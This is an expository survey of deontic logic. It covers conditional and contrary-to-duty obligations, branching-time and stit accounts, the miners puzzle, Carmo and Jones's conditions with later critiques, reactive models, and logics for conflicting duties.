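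Parent proves that strengthening a duty's condition now works by default. If a duty is on the list and no other duty on the list overrides it, we may add any further condition under which it can still be fulfilled. The duty to use a napkin therefore still holds at a meal with asparagus. The proof covers only duties on the list, not their consequences, so Smith's duty not to kill doesn't become a duty not to kill gently if he kills. Van der Torre and Tan got the same protection by fixing the order of the inference steps.

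The guarantee against drowning is weaker because it holds only if the list includes, for every exception, a rule that the exception is not normally the case. This requirement suits the asparagus example better than the cottage example. In a district where most cottages are by the sea, it would be odd to say that cottages are normally inland, yet the ban on fences should still apply there. We can read "normally" as "unless we hear otherwise" rather than as a claim about frequency, but then whoever writes the code has to decide in advance which situations are the default ones. The seaside rule is also difficult because it permits a fence rather than requiring one, while Parent's overriding rules are all obligations. Treating permissions as exceptions remains future work.

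Parent starts from lists of rules, which brings the ranking semantics close to norm-based systems, where duties are derived from an explicit code instead of possible worlds. The paper relates the ranking to one such system, constrained input/output logic, which sets aside just enough norms to keep its output consistent with the facts. The translation rewrites each duty as a pair of a condition and a requirement, and adds to the condition that no overriding rule applies. The ban on fingers becomes "if there is no asparagus, don't eat with your fingers". With no normality rules and Hansson's original definition of O(q/p), the two systems yield exactly the same duties. For the definition of Danielsson, van Fraassen and Lewis, Parent proves only that every duty the norm-based system yields for a possible condition also holds in the ranking. Neither result covers the normality ranking, which keeps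 the general ban from drowning.

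## How do time, action and knowledge change what ought to be done?

In the ranking semantics, a conditional duty becomes unconditional only when its condition is settled. To say when that happens, we need a model of time as well as a set of worlds. Richmond Thomason presented such a model in December 1970, and deontic logicians passed copies around for years before it appeared in print. In *Deontic Logic as Founded on Tense Logic*, Thomason (1981) argues that we can't tell which deontic principles are valid without an account of time.

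One example is the principle that if it ought to be that you ought to do something, then you ought to do it. At 3:00 Thomason promises his wife that he will buy a can of dog food by 4:00. If he keeps the promise, he will have to pay for the can, so it seems that it ought to be that he ought to pay. But by 3:45 he has spent all his money. He won't take the can, so he has no duty to pay for it, and the principle appears to fail.

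Thomason replies that the two judgements assume different options. Given what the man could still do at 3:30, he ought to get the dog food and he ought to pay for it. Given only what he can do at 3:45, he has neither duty, and he ought to tell his wife that he won't be bringing any. Neither set of options gives a counterexample.

### Duties on a branching tree

Thomason pictures time as a tree. Each moment has one past but may have several futures, and a history is a complete path through the tree. A sentence about the future is settled at a moment if it is true on every history through that moment. If it is true on some and false on others, it has no truth value yet.

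Each moment also has a set of acceptable histories, chosen from those that run through it, and O p is true if p is true on all of them. This is SDL's definition restricted to histories that are still open. If there is always at least one acceptable history, "ought" implies "can". Whatever is settled is also obligatory, which Thomason accepts because someone deciding what to do can choose only between open futures.

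In one of his examples, you borrow a colleague's notes, promise to return them in time for her 2:00 lecture, and take them to your home half an hour away.

| Time | Can the notes be back by 2:00? | What you ought to do now | How others may judge you |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | yes | return them by 2:00 | you have done nothing wrong yet |
| 1:45, still at home | no | phone to warn her, or take the notes straight to the lecture | you ought to be on your way |
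| 3:00, after doing neither | no | make whatever amends are still possible | you ought to have returned them, and at least ought to have called |

The original duty lapses at about 1:30, the last moment you could keep it. After that it is settled that the notes will be late, so on Thomason's definition they ought to be late. This does no harm if we are advising you what to do next, but it gives us no basis for criticizing you for being late.

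Thomason therefore adds an "ought" for passing judgement. To judge you at 1:45, we go back to a moment when you could still have kept your promise, follow the acceptable histories forward to 1:45, and ask what your duties are there. On those histories you are on the road with the notes and ought to deliver them by 2:00. We use the same "ought" when we are waiting at a red light and a car comes up behind us too fast to stop. The driver ought not to hit us, although he no longer has a choice, because "ought" in this sense implies only "could have".

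The model does not determine which histories are open, so people can cheat by treating a choice they still have as settled. In a companion paper in Hilpinen's collection, Thomason describes a man who has agreed to attend a meeting but is afraid of flying. He has never managed to board a plane, so he takes it as settled that he won't attend and concludes that he ought to write at once to excuse himself. The reasoning is formally correct, but he could still board the plane. Thomason's rule is that when we decide what we ought to do, we should ignore the probability that we won't choose to do it. We may still take other people's failings into account, so a parent may cancel an appointment because the babysitter is unreliable. Thomason admits that the rule is a "heroic standard" and that things might not go better if everyone followed it.

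### A button and four histories

Lennart Åqvist and Jaap Hoepelman combine the tree with a betterness ranking. In their system, time moves in discrete steps, and O p is true if p is true on the best histories still open. They test it on an example in which a machine has one button, which John can press or leave alone at each of two steps.

| History | First step | Second step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
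| w1 | press | press | only America blows up |
| w2 | press | don't press | the whole earth blows up |
| w3 | don't press | press | the whole earth blows up |
| w4 | don't press | don't press | nothing happens |

The best history is w4, followed by w1, with w2 and w3 tied for worst. John ought not to press at the first step, but he does. If he presses, he ought to press again. It also ought to be that if he doesn't press the first time, he doesn't press the second time. These sentences have the same structure as Chisholm's.

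Before the first step, all four histories are open and w4 is the best, so John ought not to press at the second step. Once he has pressed, only w1 and w2 remain, so he ought to press again. Two such duties contradicted each other in SDL because it could not express that they hold at different moments. The tree system also has an operator for "one step ago", which lets us describe the violation by saying that one step ago it was obligatory that John not press now, and he is pressing.

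The treatment is flawed because it puts O outside one conditional and inside the other, although the two sentences seem to have the same form. It also uses the material conditional to describe what John must do after pressing, so that conditional is trivially true on w4, where he never presses.

The method also works only if the violation comes before the duty it triggers. It therefore doesn't help Jones while he can still set out, and it doesn't apply to Forrester's case or the cottage rules, where no time separates the violation from the duty. Hilpinen and McNamara cite the logician Andrew Jones, and Prakken and Sergot, for influential arguments that time is inessential to Chisholm's puzzle. Thomason and a co-author later concluded that the puzzle has no single solution because it combines several problems, including how context determines which options an "ought" takes into account and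 how general rules differ from "oughts" about a single occasion.

### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

A history includes events that nobody controls. Suppose you ought to pay someone 50 dollars tomorrow. You pay on every acceptable history, so no acceptable history includes a heart attack that prevents you from paying. Thomason accepts the conclusion that you ought not to have such a heart attack, which he calls peculiar to say but not false. Others would prefer a logic that separates what people do from what happens to them.

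The usual first step is to add an operator for agency, stit, where stit p means "the agent sees to it that p". We can then write an agent's duty as O(stit p), or "it ought to be that the agent sees to it that p". This defines what an agent ought to do in terms of what ought to be, which deontic logicians call the Meinong–Chisholm reduction.

The new agency operator, stit ("sees to it that"), is useful for expressing a duty not to interfere. Jeeves, a valet, must not see to it that his employer Bertie's teeth are brushed, or that they are unbrushed, for instance by hiding the toothbrush. If p is "Bertie's teeth are brushed", Jeeves's duties are O¬stit p and O¬stit¬p. Without the agency operator, the closest formula is ¬O p & ¬O¬p, which makes the brushing optional but doesn't forbid Jeeves to interfere.

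Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff based their account of agency on the branching tree. At each moment, an agent's choices divide the open histories into groups. By acting, the agent selects a group, but chance and other people determine which history in the group comes about. The agent sees to it that p if p is true on every history in the chosen group. Some versions also require that p was not already settled, so nobody counts as seeing to it that the sun rises.

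*Session 10*, a set of course notes from Ruhr University Bochum, gives an example in which the reduction works well. Albert can do his best in a competition or take it easy. Taking it easy leads to an outcome worth 2. Doing his best leads to one worth at least 5, or 8 if he wins the medal. He wins on the best history, so it ought to be that he wins. But none of his choices guarantees a win, so it is false that it ought to be that he sees to it that he wins. He ought only to do his best.

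John Horty found a case where the reduction gives the wrong answer. You have 5 dollars and can keep them or stake them on a bet that leaves you with 10 dollars or nothing. The best history is the one where you end up with 10 dollars, which requires betting, so it ought to be that you bet. But if you know nothing about the odds, it seems wrong to say that you *ought to* bet, since you might lose everything.

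Horty's solution, in *Agency and obligation* (1996), is to compare choices instead of individual histories. One choice is at least as good as another if each of its possible outcomes is at least as good as every possible outcome of the other. If the outcome also depends on what other people do, this must hold separately for each combination of their choices. A choice dominates another if it is at least as good and the reverse is not true. With finitely many choices, you ought to see to it that p if every undominated choice guarantees p.

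Suppose you have 5 dollars and can either keep it or bet it, which would leave you with 10 dollars or 0. Neither choice dominates the other, so you have no duty to bet and no duty to refrain. If the worst result of betting were 6 dollars, betting would dominate and you would have a duty to bet.

According to the Stanford article, Sven Danielsson objected that similar problems arise where no agent is involved. If a machine decides at random whether to stake the money, the best history is still one where it bets and wins, but it is odd to say that it ought to be that the machine bets. If he is right, the mistake lies in reading O as truth on the best histories, and the reduction might work with a better reading. Jan Broersen and Leendert van der Torre, and separately McNamara, have also asked whether Horty's argument works against other readings of O.

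Horty's operator obeys the same basic axioms as SDL's, including inheritance, so it does not solve Ross's letter puzzle. Dominance also ignores probabilities, so you would still have no duty to bet if you had a 99 per cent chance of winning. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, include probabilities by basing duties on an agent's beliefs and on expected utility, the average value of the outcomes, weighted by probability.

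### Judging the result or the steps

The stit operator describes actions by their results and has no names for the acts themselves. Dynamic logic, which computer scientists use to reason about programs, names them. It treats an act α as a set of transitions from one state to another, and [α]p means that every way of doing α ends in a state where p is true. In 1988 John-Jules Meyer used dynamic logic to apply O and F to acts, as von Wright had done in 1951.

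Meyer marks bad states with Anderson's violation constant, V. An act α is forbidden if [α]V is true, which means that doing α always ends in a violation. It is obligatory if *not* doing it always ends in a violation. Driving to work is therefore not forbidden just because some people speed on the way, since people can also drive there without speeding.

On this account, whether an act is forbidden depends only on the state it ends in. Suppose a cashier takes money from the till at lunchtime and puts it back before closing. If V means that something is missing, "take the money and then put it back" is not forbidden, because nothing is missing at the end. The Stanford article calls norms that apply only to the final state "goal norms", and those that also apply to the states an act passes through "process norms". Ron van der Meyden developed a logic of process norms in 1996.

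Hilpinen and McNamara describe a related approach that classifies the steps themselves as legal or illegal. An act is forbidden if every possible way of performing it is an illegal step. Taking the money is then wrong whatever the cashier does next. Other rules are about results. If you have promised to have a lawn mown by Saturday, it may not matter how or when you get it done.

Classifying the steps avoids the problem of duties after a violation, which would return if we kept Meyer's definition and let V stay true forever once a violation occurred. V would then still be true in the cashier's final state, as it should be after a theft, but it would also be true at the end of every later act. After one theft, everything would therefore be forbidden, including putting the money back. Everything would also be obligatory, because not doing something would end in a state where V is true too.

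### Ten miners and two shafts

Thomason described the acceptable histories as the ones an oracle who knew everything relevant would recommend, and he deliberately ignored the complications of ignorance. In *Ifs and Oughts*, Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) consider a case where what we ought to do depends on what we don't know. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and we don't know which. Flood water is coming, and we have enough sandbags to block one shaft. All ten miners will live if we block the shaft they are in and drown if we block the other. If we block neither, the water will divide between the shafts and kill only the miner lowest down.

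| Choice | Survivors if they are in A | Survivors if they are in B | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

We ought to block neither shaft. Going by the average, we should block A only if the probability that the miners are there is above 90 per cent. But the following argument also looks good:

1. If the miners are in A, we ought to block A.
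2. If the miners are in B, we ought to block B.
3. They are in A or in B.
4. So either we ought to block A or we ought to block B.

The earlier theories don't help. If the miners are in A, that is already settled, and on the best open history we block A. So the rule that lets us detach a duty when its condition is settled gives us a duty to block A, which we would be reckless to act on. A single betterness ranking of all the worlds also fails, because in the best worlds we happen to block the right shaft. Horty's dominance test gives no answer even if we treat the two possible locations like another person's choices, since saving 9 miners in either case neither dominates nor is dominated by saving 10 in one case and 0 in the other.

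Many philosophers distinguish an objective "ought", which depends on all the facts, from a subjective one, which depends on what the agent knows. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen 2019) includes both in a stit logic. On this view, we subjectively ought to block neither shaft but objectively ought to block one, so the two claims do not contradict each other. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that an adviser who knows where the miners are can tell us, "No, you ought to block shaft A". She is disagreeing with us, not just using the word in another sense. Another adviser might know more than we do about how the water will flow but still not know where the miners are. Her advice would fit neither sense, so we would need a third "ought", and further cases would require more.

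Another option is to put "ought" outside the conditionals, so that the first premise becomes "it ought to be that if the miners are in A, we block A". The original conclusion no longer follows, but it does follow that we ought to block one of the shafts. In standard systems every ideal world is possible for all we know, so in each of them the miners are in A or in B and, by the revised premises, we block the shaft they are in.

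Kolodny and MacFarlane make "ought" depend on an information state, which is the set of worlds that might be actual given what is known. This information determines which of these worlds are ideal, and "if" temporarily adds an assumption to the information. A world where the miners are in A and we block neither shaft is ideal while we don't know where they are, but not once we learn that they are in A. No fixed ranking of worlds allows this change. On this account, all three premises are true and the conclusion is false.

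This solution requires giving up modus ponens. If the miners are in fact in A, the premise "If the miners are in A, we ought to block A" is true and so is its condition, but it is false that we ought to block A. Rejecting reasoning by cases instead would not be enough, because a simpler argument causes trouble without it. If that premise is true and it is not true that we ought to block A, it follows that the miners are not in A. But we can't find out where the miners are by thinking about our duties, so Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that modus ponens must be at fault. The rule remains safe when we *know* that the condition is true, which covers most everyday uses.

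Reasoning by cases still works when the same act is best in every case. If a pump would save all ten miners wherever they are, we ought to use it. Blocking one shaft is different because it could mean either of two acts, each of which is right in one case and disastrous in the other. If our duty depends on where the miners are, we can't act on it until we find out.

Some later accounts keep modus ponens. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) rejects it too, but modifies Kratzer's semantics so that "ought" depends on how the context divides up the possibilities. Wolfgang Schwarz has pointed out another difficulty, that many accounts imply we ought to save all ten miners. For all we know, we might block the right shaft, and the best worlds seem to be those where we do. Kolodny and MacFarlane suggest a requirement that would avoid this: we ought to bring something about only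 if we can knowingly perform an act that we know will achieve it. We can knowingly block shaft A, but until we learn where the miners are, we don't know that this will save them.

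## How do ideal duties differ from actual ones after a breach?

Once Jones has decided to stay at home, he seems both to be failing in a duty to help his neighbours and to have a duty not to tell them he is coming. The ranking semantics can give either duty, depending on which worlds we rank, but no single ranking gives both. Some logicians therefore use two operators, one for what ought ideally to be the case and one for what the agent ought to do now.

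### Ideal and sub-ideal versions of a world

Jones and Pörn (1985), in *Ideality, sub-ideality and deontic logic*, added a second class of worlds to SDL. Every world has ideal versions and also sub-ideal versions, which fall short in some way. Governatori, in *Ideality and Subideality from a Computational Point of View*, lists the conditions:

- Every world has at least one version of each kind.
- No world is both an ideal and a sub-ideal version of the same world.
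- Every world is either an ideal or a sub-ideal version of itself.

Something is "deontically necessary" if it is true in every version of the world, ideal or sub-ideal. It *ought* to be the case if it is true in all the ideal versions and false in at least one sub-ideal version. So only what can fail counts as a duty, which rules out the trivial duty to return the car or not return it. Inheritance also fails in some cases. If a man has sinned in every version of his world, he may have a duty to repent, but it doesn't follow that he ought to have sinned. Ross's letter remains a problem, because there is normally a sub-ideal version in which you neither mail the letter nor burn it.

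Jones and Pörn wanted both kinds of detachment. We can express "if he does not help, he ought not to tell" by making the whole conditional deontically necessary. By the third condition, whatever is deontically necessary is true, so if he stays at home, he ought not to tell. This does not contradict the duty to help and the rule about telling, because together they imply only that he ought to tell *in the ideal versions*.

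But the pragmatic oddity returns. Jones ought to help and ought not to tell, so in every ideal version he helps without telling them. The rule that he should tell them if he helps also holds in those versions, so he breaks it in every one.

The cottage rules cause a worse problem. Gabbay and Straßer (2012), in *Reactive Standard Deontic Logic*, point out that Chisholm's story becomes the fence story if we replace "he helps" with "there is no fence" and "he tells" with "there is no white fence". If there is a fence, every ideal version must then contain both no fence and a white fence, which is impossible. Jones dropped the third condition in 1991, but without it we can no longer infer a rule's truth from its deontic necessity, so we lose this route to factual detachment.

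### Two sets of open worlds

José Carmo and Andrew Jones took a different approach in 1997. They stopped asking one set of ideal worlds to answer two questions. Gabbay and Schlechta (2010) restate the system, which has three main parts:

- The *actually open* worlds are those that can still come about as things now stand.
- The *potentially open* worlds include all of these, the actual world, and perhaps others.
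- A context function assigns to each set of worlds, or "context", the propositions that are obligatory in it.

A proposition is *actually* obligatory if the function assigns it to the set of actually open worlds and it is false in at least one of them. It is *ideally* obligatory if both conditions hold for the potentially open worlds. O(q/p) is true if p and q are compatible and q is obligatory in every context that consists of p-worlds and in which q is still possible.

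We can apply this to Chisholm's story by ranking the four combinations from best to worst: Jones helps and tells, helps without telling, does neither, or tells without helping. Carmo and Jones don't require a ranking, but it makes an example easy to build. If the obligatory propositions in any context are those true in its best world, all three of Chisholm's rules hold.

All four worlds are potentially open. Jones helps and tells in the best of them, so ideally he ought to do both. Only the two worlds where he stays at home are actually open. In the better of these he doesn't tell, so his actual duty is not to tell. We can state his violation by saying that he ideally ought to help and doesn't. Neither operator makes it obligatory to help without telling, so the pragmatic oddity does not arise.

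He has no actual duty to stay at home, because he does so in every world that is actually open. This improves on the restricted rule in the ranking semantics, which made everything settled a duty. The same clause helps with Forrester's murderer, Smith. If it is fixed that he will kill his mother, he has an actual duty to kill her gently but no actual duty to kill her, and he still has an ideal duty not to kill her.

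A person's decision can be enough to determine which options are actually open to him. In *Reactive Kripke Models and Contrary to Duty Obligations*, Gabbay (2008) quotes a case from Carmo and Jones in which a man decides not to go, although it is still potentially possible for him to help. Thomason would object that a man who is afraid of flying should not treat his own refusal to board as settled. Carmo and Jones can reply that the man still has an ideal duty to attend the meeting, so he cannot escape criticism by deciding not to board.

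### Which conditions can the context function satisfy?

The approach depends on what we require of the context function. Carmo and Jones's 1997 paper contains five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| (a) | Nothing impossible is obligatory. |
| (b) | If two propositions are true in the same worlds of a context, both are obligatory there or neither is. |
| (c) | If two propositions are obligatory in a context, so is their conjunction. |
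| (d) | If q is obligatory in a context, then in any wider context it is obligatory that either q is true or the narrower context does not obtain. |
| (e) | What is obligatory in a context stays obligatory in any narrower context where it is still possible. |

The Jones example satisfies (a) to (d) but not (e). Telling is obligatory when all four worlds are considered, and it is still possible if he stays at home. By (e), it would still be obligatory in that case, which contradicts Chisholm's third sentence.

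In a 1996 philosophy term paper for which Jones was the adviser, Kjos-Hanssen noticed that condition (e) can conflict with the others (*Models of the Chisholm set*, 2016). Carmo and Jones responded in 2002 by weakening (c), so that two obligations combine only if it is possible to fulfil both.

Gabbay and Schlechta found other problems in the 2002 system. They gave a model that satisfies all its axioms but violates condition (d), so the axioms are too weak to capture that condition. This doesn't contradict Carmo and Jones, who had claimed only that the axioms were sound. Condition (d) also produces a relative of Ross's paradox. Suppose that if you water the plants, you ought to post a letter as well. By (d), it is unconditionally obligatory that you either do both or don't water the plants, which is an odd duty.

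Their repair replaces the context function with a ranking and uses the best accessible worlds to determine both conditional and unconditional duties. For simplicity, they keep only one kind of accessibility and allow trivial duties again. They ask whether someone who is unable to kill his grandmother should be free of the duty not to kill her, and add, "No laws for jail inmates?" The mathematics of the repaired system is well understood, but the system has only one set of open worlds, so it no longer separates ideal from actual duties.

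### An unrelated duty

Weakening (c) was not enough. Kjos-Hanssen (2017), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, derived an absurd result from (b), (d) and (e) alone. Suppose Jones ought to help, and take any unrelated proposition, such as that he dyes his hair green.

1. Consider only the worlds where he helps or doesn't dye his hair. Helping is still possible there, so by (e) it is still obligatory.
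2. Now return to the context of all worlds. By (d), it is obligatory that he helps or that we are outside the narrower context. The worlds outside it are those where he dyes his hair and doesn't help, so it is obligatory that he helps or dyes his hair.
3. Next, consider only the worlds where he doesn't help. He can still make "he helps or dyes his hair" true, so by (e) it is still obligatory.
4. In those worlds, this proposition is true exactly when he dyes his hair. So by (b), if Jones doesn't help, he ought to dye his hair green.

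The same argument shows that he ought *not* to dye it. With the original (c), these two duties would combine into an obligatory contradiction, which (a) rules out. The weaker (c) does not combine them, but Jones still has both. When one duty or breach gives rise to many unrelated duties, logicians call it "deontic explosion".

Kjos-Hanssen argues that (d) and (e) belong to different notions of obligation, both based on the ideal worlds of a context. On the weaker notion, a proposition is obligatory if it is true in all the ideal worlds. On the stronger notion, it is obligatory only if it is also false in every other world of the context. If the only ideal world is the one where Jones helps and tells, then on the weaker notion he ought to help, ought to tell, and ought to do both, while on the stronger notion only doing both is obligatory.

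Condition (d) suits the weaker notion if our standards never become stricter when we narrow the context. Condition (e) suits the stronger notion if we also relax those standards only when we have to. I find this persuasive because it explains why each condition looks reasonable on its own. But the stronger notion has a serious drawback, since in this example we can't use it to say simply that Jones ought to help.

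The choice of ideal worlds also produces a betterness ranking. Prakken and Sergot had argued that contrary-to-duty obligations require such a ranking, while Carmo and Jones thought the key was what is settled. In Kjos-Hanssen's middle position, the ranking comes from asking what is ideal once each possible context is settled.

### The revision and the exam

Carmo and Jones published a revised system in 2022, in *Carmo and Jones' logic for contrary-to-duty obligations revised*. It includes a condition (f), under which a proposition obligatory in each of two contexts is also obligatory in their union. Condition (f) follows from the original (a) to (d), but is weaker than (d) in combination with the rest. Kjos-Hanssen's 2026 result about exam grades shows that (b), (e) and (f) still produce a limited explosion.

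Suppose James is taking an exam with grades from A down to F. Given that he gets an A or a B, the grade ought to be an A. Given that he gets a C or a D, it ought to be a C.

1. By (b), "he gets an A or a C" is obligatory in both contexts, because it amounts to getting an A in the first and a C in the second.
2. By (f), it is obligatory given that he gets an A, B, C or D.
3. Now suppose that he can't get an A. He can still get a C, so by (e), "he gets an A or a C" remains obligatory given that he gets a B, C or D.
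4. By (b), he ought to get a C, even though he could get a B.

The third step looks like the mistake. "An A or a C" was obligatory only because an A was available, and (e) keeps it obligatory after an A is no longer available. If we use the best world of each context, as in the example with Jones, James ought to get a B.

Kjos-Hanssen also worked out every finite model of the original 1997 system, with all five conditions and the stronger (c), and found only three kinds. In the first, nothing is obligatory. In the second, only what is true throughout a context is obligatory. In the third, there is a single forbidden world, and the only real duty is to avoid it where possible.

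This result is a more serious problem for the system than the exam example. Jones can fail to help in two ways, by telling his neighbours that he is coming or by saying nothing. A duty to help would have to forbid both worlds, but the system allows only one forbidden world. A contrary-to-duty obligation needs a better and a worse way of breaking the first duty, so the strongest version of the system cannot represent the cases it was meant for.

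Weaker versions of the system, which keep either (d) or (e) but not both, do better, as the diagnosis of two notions would suggest. For a duty to do one thing and a second duty that applies if the first is broken, Kjos-Hanssen describes one smallest model that satisfies (a), (b), (c) and (e), and another that satisfies (a) to (d). The proof assistant Lean has checked all the mathematical claims in the 2026 paper, including the exam argument, the classification and a proof that none of the five original conditions follows from the other four. So the conclusions do follow from the assumptions, and a defender of the 2022 system would have to reject the assumptions about grades or accept the result.

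### Links that change as we use them

Dov Gabbay proposed a different way to model what remains open. In his *reactive* models, leaving a world or following a link between worlds can switch other links on or off, whereas the links in the usual models stay fixed.

Gabbay illustrates this with the cottage fence. The agent begins at point a, which has links to points b and c. From b, one link leads to a white fence and another to a fence of a different colour. From c, a link leads to having no fence, which is ideal from the standpoint of a. There are two switches:

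| Move | Link it switches off | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| leaving a in either direction | from c to "no fence" | a fence, but only through b |
| going from a to b | from b to "fence of another colour" | only a white fence |

The first switch represents the agent's circumstances, which make it impossible to comply with the ban. The second represents the rule that any fence must be white. An agent who goes to c gets stuck there, and one who goes to b can only continue to a white fence. If we started at b, neither switch would operate and the agent could reach either kind of fence. So what is possible at a point depends on how the agent got there.

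The links in a reactive diagram show what is potentially possible if we ignore the switches, and what is actually possible if we apply them. This gives us Carmo and Jones's distinction without a context function, which Gabbay considers needlessly powerful. The four-world case supports his view, since there are 16 contexts and the function assigns one of 65,536 possible sets of propositions to each. With a reactive diagram, we only have to specify some links and switches.

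The movement need not take time. Gabbay compares it to the method of "virtual work" in mechanics, in which engineers analyse a structure at rest by imagining a slight displacement. The approach can therefore handle the fence case, where both rules apply at once, and it extends easily to longer chains of rules. For example, if the fence isn't white, the owner must paint it, and if it won't take paint, the owner must demolish it.

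Chisholm's own story is harder, because Jones would have to tell his neighbours before he goes. Gabbay first puts the switches for both conditional rules into one diagram, but this blocks every path, so he uses two diagrams, one for each rule. A single diagram is enough if we replace telling with wearing overalls, which happens at the same time as going.

Gabbay and Straßer later turned the idea into a logic with two operators, one that follows the switches and one that ignores them. It passes the substitution test that Jones and Pörn's system failed, so the same treatment works for Chisholm's story and for the fence. But neither operator means "obligatory", so Gabbay and Straßer have to express a duty by a long combination of the two, which depends on the depth of the diagram. Even "there is a fence" needs a complicated formula. They acknowledge these drawbacks and argue that the diagrams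 are intuitive enough to make up for them. That may be true for someone studying a particular case, but the diagrams are less helpful to someone who has to translate a whole statute.

### Obligations that are closed under improvement

The systems so far are mainly meant to determine which duties hold after a breach. In *A semantics for obligations*, Gabbay and Schlechta (2008) take up the prior question of what makes a proposition an obligation. They start from Ross's paradox and trace it to negation. If posting a letter is good, not posting it is bad, so we shouldn't be free to join the negation of one duty to another duty with "or".

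They begin with a list of basic obligations. One situation is at least as good as another if it fulfils every basic obligation that the other fulfils. The distance between two situations is the set of basic obligations on which they differ. Their definition, which they call tentative, says that a proposition is a derived obligation if it meets two requirements:

- It is closed under improvement: if it is true in one situation, it is true in every situation that is at least as good.
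- It is an "improving neighbourhood" of the ideal cases: it includes those cases, and whenever it includes some other situation, it also includes everything between that situation and the nearest ideal cases that are at least as good.

If the basic obligations are independent, so that any combination of them can be fulfilled, the first requirement is enough for any proposition that is true in at least one situation.

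Suppose you ought to post a letter and ought to water the plants. The proposition that you post the letter or *don't* water the plants is true if you do neither, but false if you only water the plants, which is better than doing neither. It is therefore not closed under improvement, so no such obligation follows. The proposition that you post the letter or water the plants is closed under improvement. Apart from the trivial proposition that is always true, the only derived obligations here are to post, to water, to do both, and to do at least one.

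Inheritance therefore fails in general, but many instances of it still hold. We may weaken an obligation as long as the weaker one doesn't include a situation while excluding another that is at least as good. If not burning the letter is also a basic obligation, this condition blocks Ross's original example too, because "you post it or burn it" includes burning the letter but excludes keeping it on your desk, which is better.

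The definition is less successful with the borrowed car. If the only basic obligation is to return it by noon, then returning it late is no better than never returning it, because neither fulfils the obligation. "You return the car" is true if you return it late and false if you never do, so it is not a derived obligation. To make it an obligation, we have to add a separate duty to return the car. The definition avoids the extra condition that neighbourhood semantics needed, but whoever writes the list of duties has to include such duties explicitly.

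Gabbay and Schlechta deliberately leave contrary-to-duty obligations aside, so their definition doesn't specify what Jones should do after a breach. It does suggest another way to block the exam argument. If a B is better than a C, then "he gets an A or a C" is not closed under improvement when all four grades are possible. On this view, the argument fails at the second step, where (f) combines the two contexts, and (e) is not solely responsible.

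### Deciding what is fixed

Carmo and Jones's system and the reactive models both need someone to decide which possibilities a breach has closed. Suppose an inland owner has put up a red fence and could take it down this afternoon, but intends to keep it. If that intention counts as closing the possibility of removal, the owner has an actual duty to paint the fence white and an ideal duty to have no fence. Otherwise, the owner's actual duty is to take the fence down.

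Carmo and Jones can state either answer in a short formula, and their two operators preserve the original ban in both cases. A reactive model represents the same choice as a switch at the starting point, which Gabbay says may stand for either the agent's intention or an outside restriction. The diagram clearly shows which paths are closed, but not why. In their 2010 analysis, Gabbay and Schlechta recommend writing intentions and changes over time into the formulas. That would make the formulas longer, but an inspector could then distinguish an owner who cannot remove the fence from one who doesn't want to.

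## What follows when duties conflict?

Sometimes a person can't avoid breaking a duty. Suppose you promise one friend that you will meet Jones this afternoon, and then promise another friend that you won't. You also ought to visit Tom, and if you visit him you ought to hand over a letter. Let j be "you meet Jones", t "you visit Tom" and l "you hand over the letter". Your duties are O j, O¬j, O t and O(t → l).

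You will break a promise whatever you do about Jones, but that conflict has nothing to do with Tom. The Stanford article uses this example to test logics that allow conflicts. A good logic should allow all four duties and still imply O l, without also implying duties to do unrelated things.

### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

SDL fails immediately, because axiom D rules out having both O j and O¬j. Dropping D doesn't help:

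1. In SDL two duties always join into one, so O j and O¬j give O(j & ¬j).
2. A contradiction implies every sentence q.
3. By inheritance, O(j & ¬j) gives O q.

You ought to hand over the letter, but you also ought to burn it. In 1962 E. J. Lemmon tried to allow for such dilemmas by giving up the principle that "ought" implies "can". According to Lou Goble's survey in the 2013 handbook edited by Gabbay and colleagues, the proof above still holds without that principle.

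The proof relies on joining, on inheritance, and on the principle that a contradiction implies everything. Logicians have tried dropping each one. But the good inference to O l normally uses joining and inheritance too. We join O t and O(t → l) into a duty to do both, and since doing both implies l, inheritance gives O l.

### Giving up joining

In Hilpinen's collection, Peter Schotch and Raymond Jennings blamed joining. They wanted to keep inheritance because we use it to persuade people that they are committed to the consequences of their moral principles. They thought deontic logicians had accepted joining mainly because it was part of the modal logic they had borrowed.

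A simple model without joining has several sets of ideal worlds, one for each standard of conduct. O p is true if p is true throughout at least one set. You meet Jones (j) in all the worlds of one set and avoid him in all the worlds of another, so both promises bind you. But j & ¬j isn't true throughout any set, so the conflict doesn't make everything obligatory.

But O l no longer follows. Suppose that in one set you always visit Tom but keep the letter, and in the other you never visit him. The first set makes O t true, and the second makes O(t → l) true because t is false throughout it. You don't always hand over the letter in either set.

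The seemingly natural rule that two duties may be joined whenever they are consistent with each other restores O l, but also a version of the explosion. By inheritance, O j gives O(j ∨ q) and O¬j gives O(¬j ∨ q). If q is possible, these two duties are consistent, so we may join them. Since one of j and ¬j must be false, the result is equivalent to q, so everything possible is obligatory, including burning down Tom's house.

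### Fight or serve

In 1973 Bas van Fraassen proposed starting from commands. In the simplest version, you ought to do whatever is necessary to carry out some particular command. "Meet Jones" and "don't meet Jones" then produce conflicting duties but no explosion. Van Fraassen saw that this was too weak, and credited the point to Robert Stalnaker. Horty later gave the puzzle its usual form:

1. Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service.
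2. Smith ought not to fight in the army.
3. So Smith ought to perform alternative service.

The first duty might come from the law and the second from Smith's conscience. The argument looks valid, but neither duty alone requires alternative service. The letter example raises the same problem, because t → l means "you don't visit Tom or you hand over the letter", and the duty to visit rules out the first option.

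Van Fraassen's fuller proposal therefore uses sets of commands. You ought to do something if it is necessary for carrying out every command in some consistent set. "Visit Tom" and "if you visit Tom, hand over the letter" form such a set, so you ought to hand over the letter. No consistent set contains both commands about Jones, so nothing absurd follows.

As Goble's survey explains, the conclusion follows from the *commands* but not from the duties alone. Suppose the only commands are "fight" and "don't fight". Smith ought to fight or serve, because fighting implies fighting or serving, and Smith also ought not to fight. But no command concerns alternative service, so it would be wrong to conclude that Smith ought to perform it. Before accepting the argument, we need to know whether "fight or serve" was itself a command or only a consequence of one, and people often know their duties without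 knowing this.

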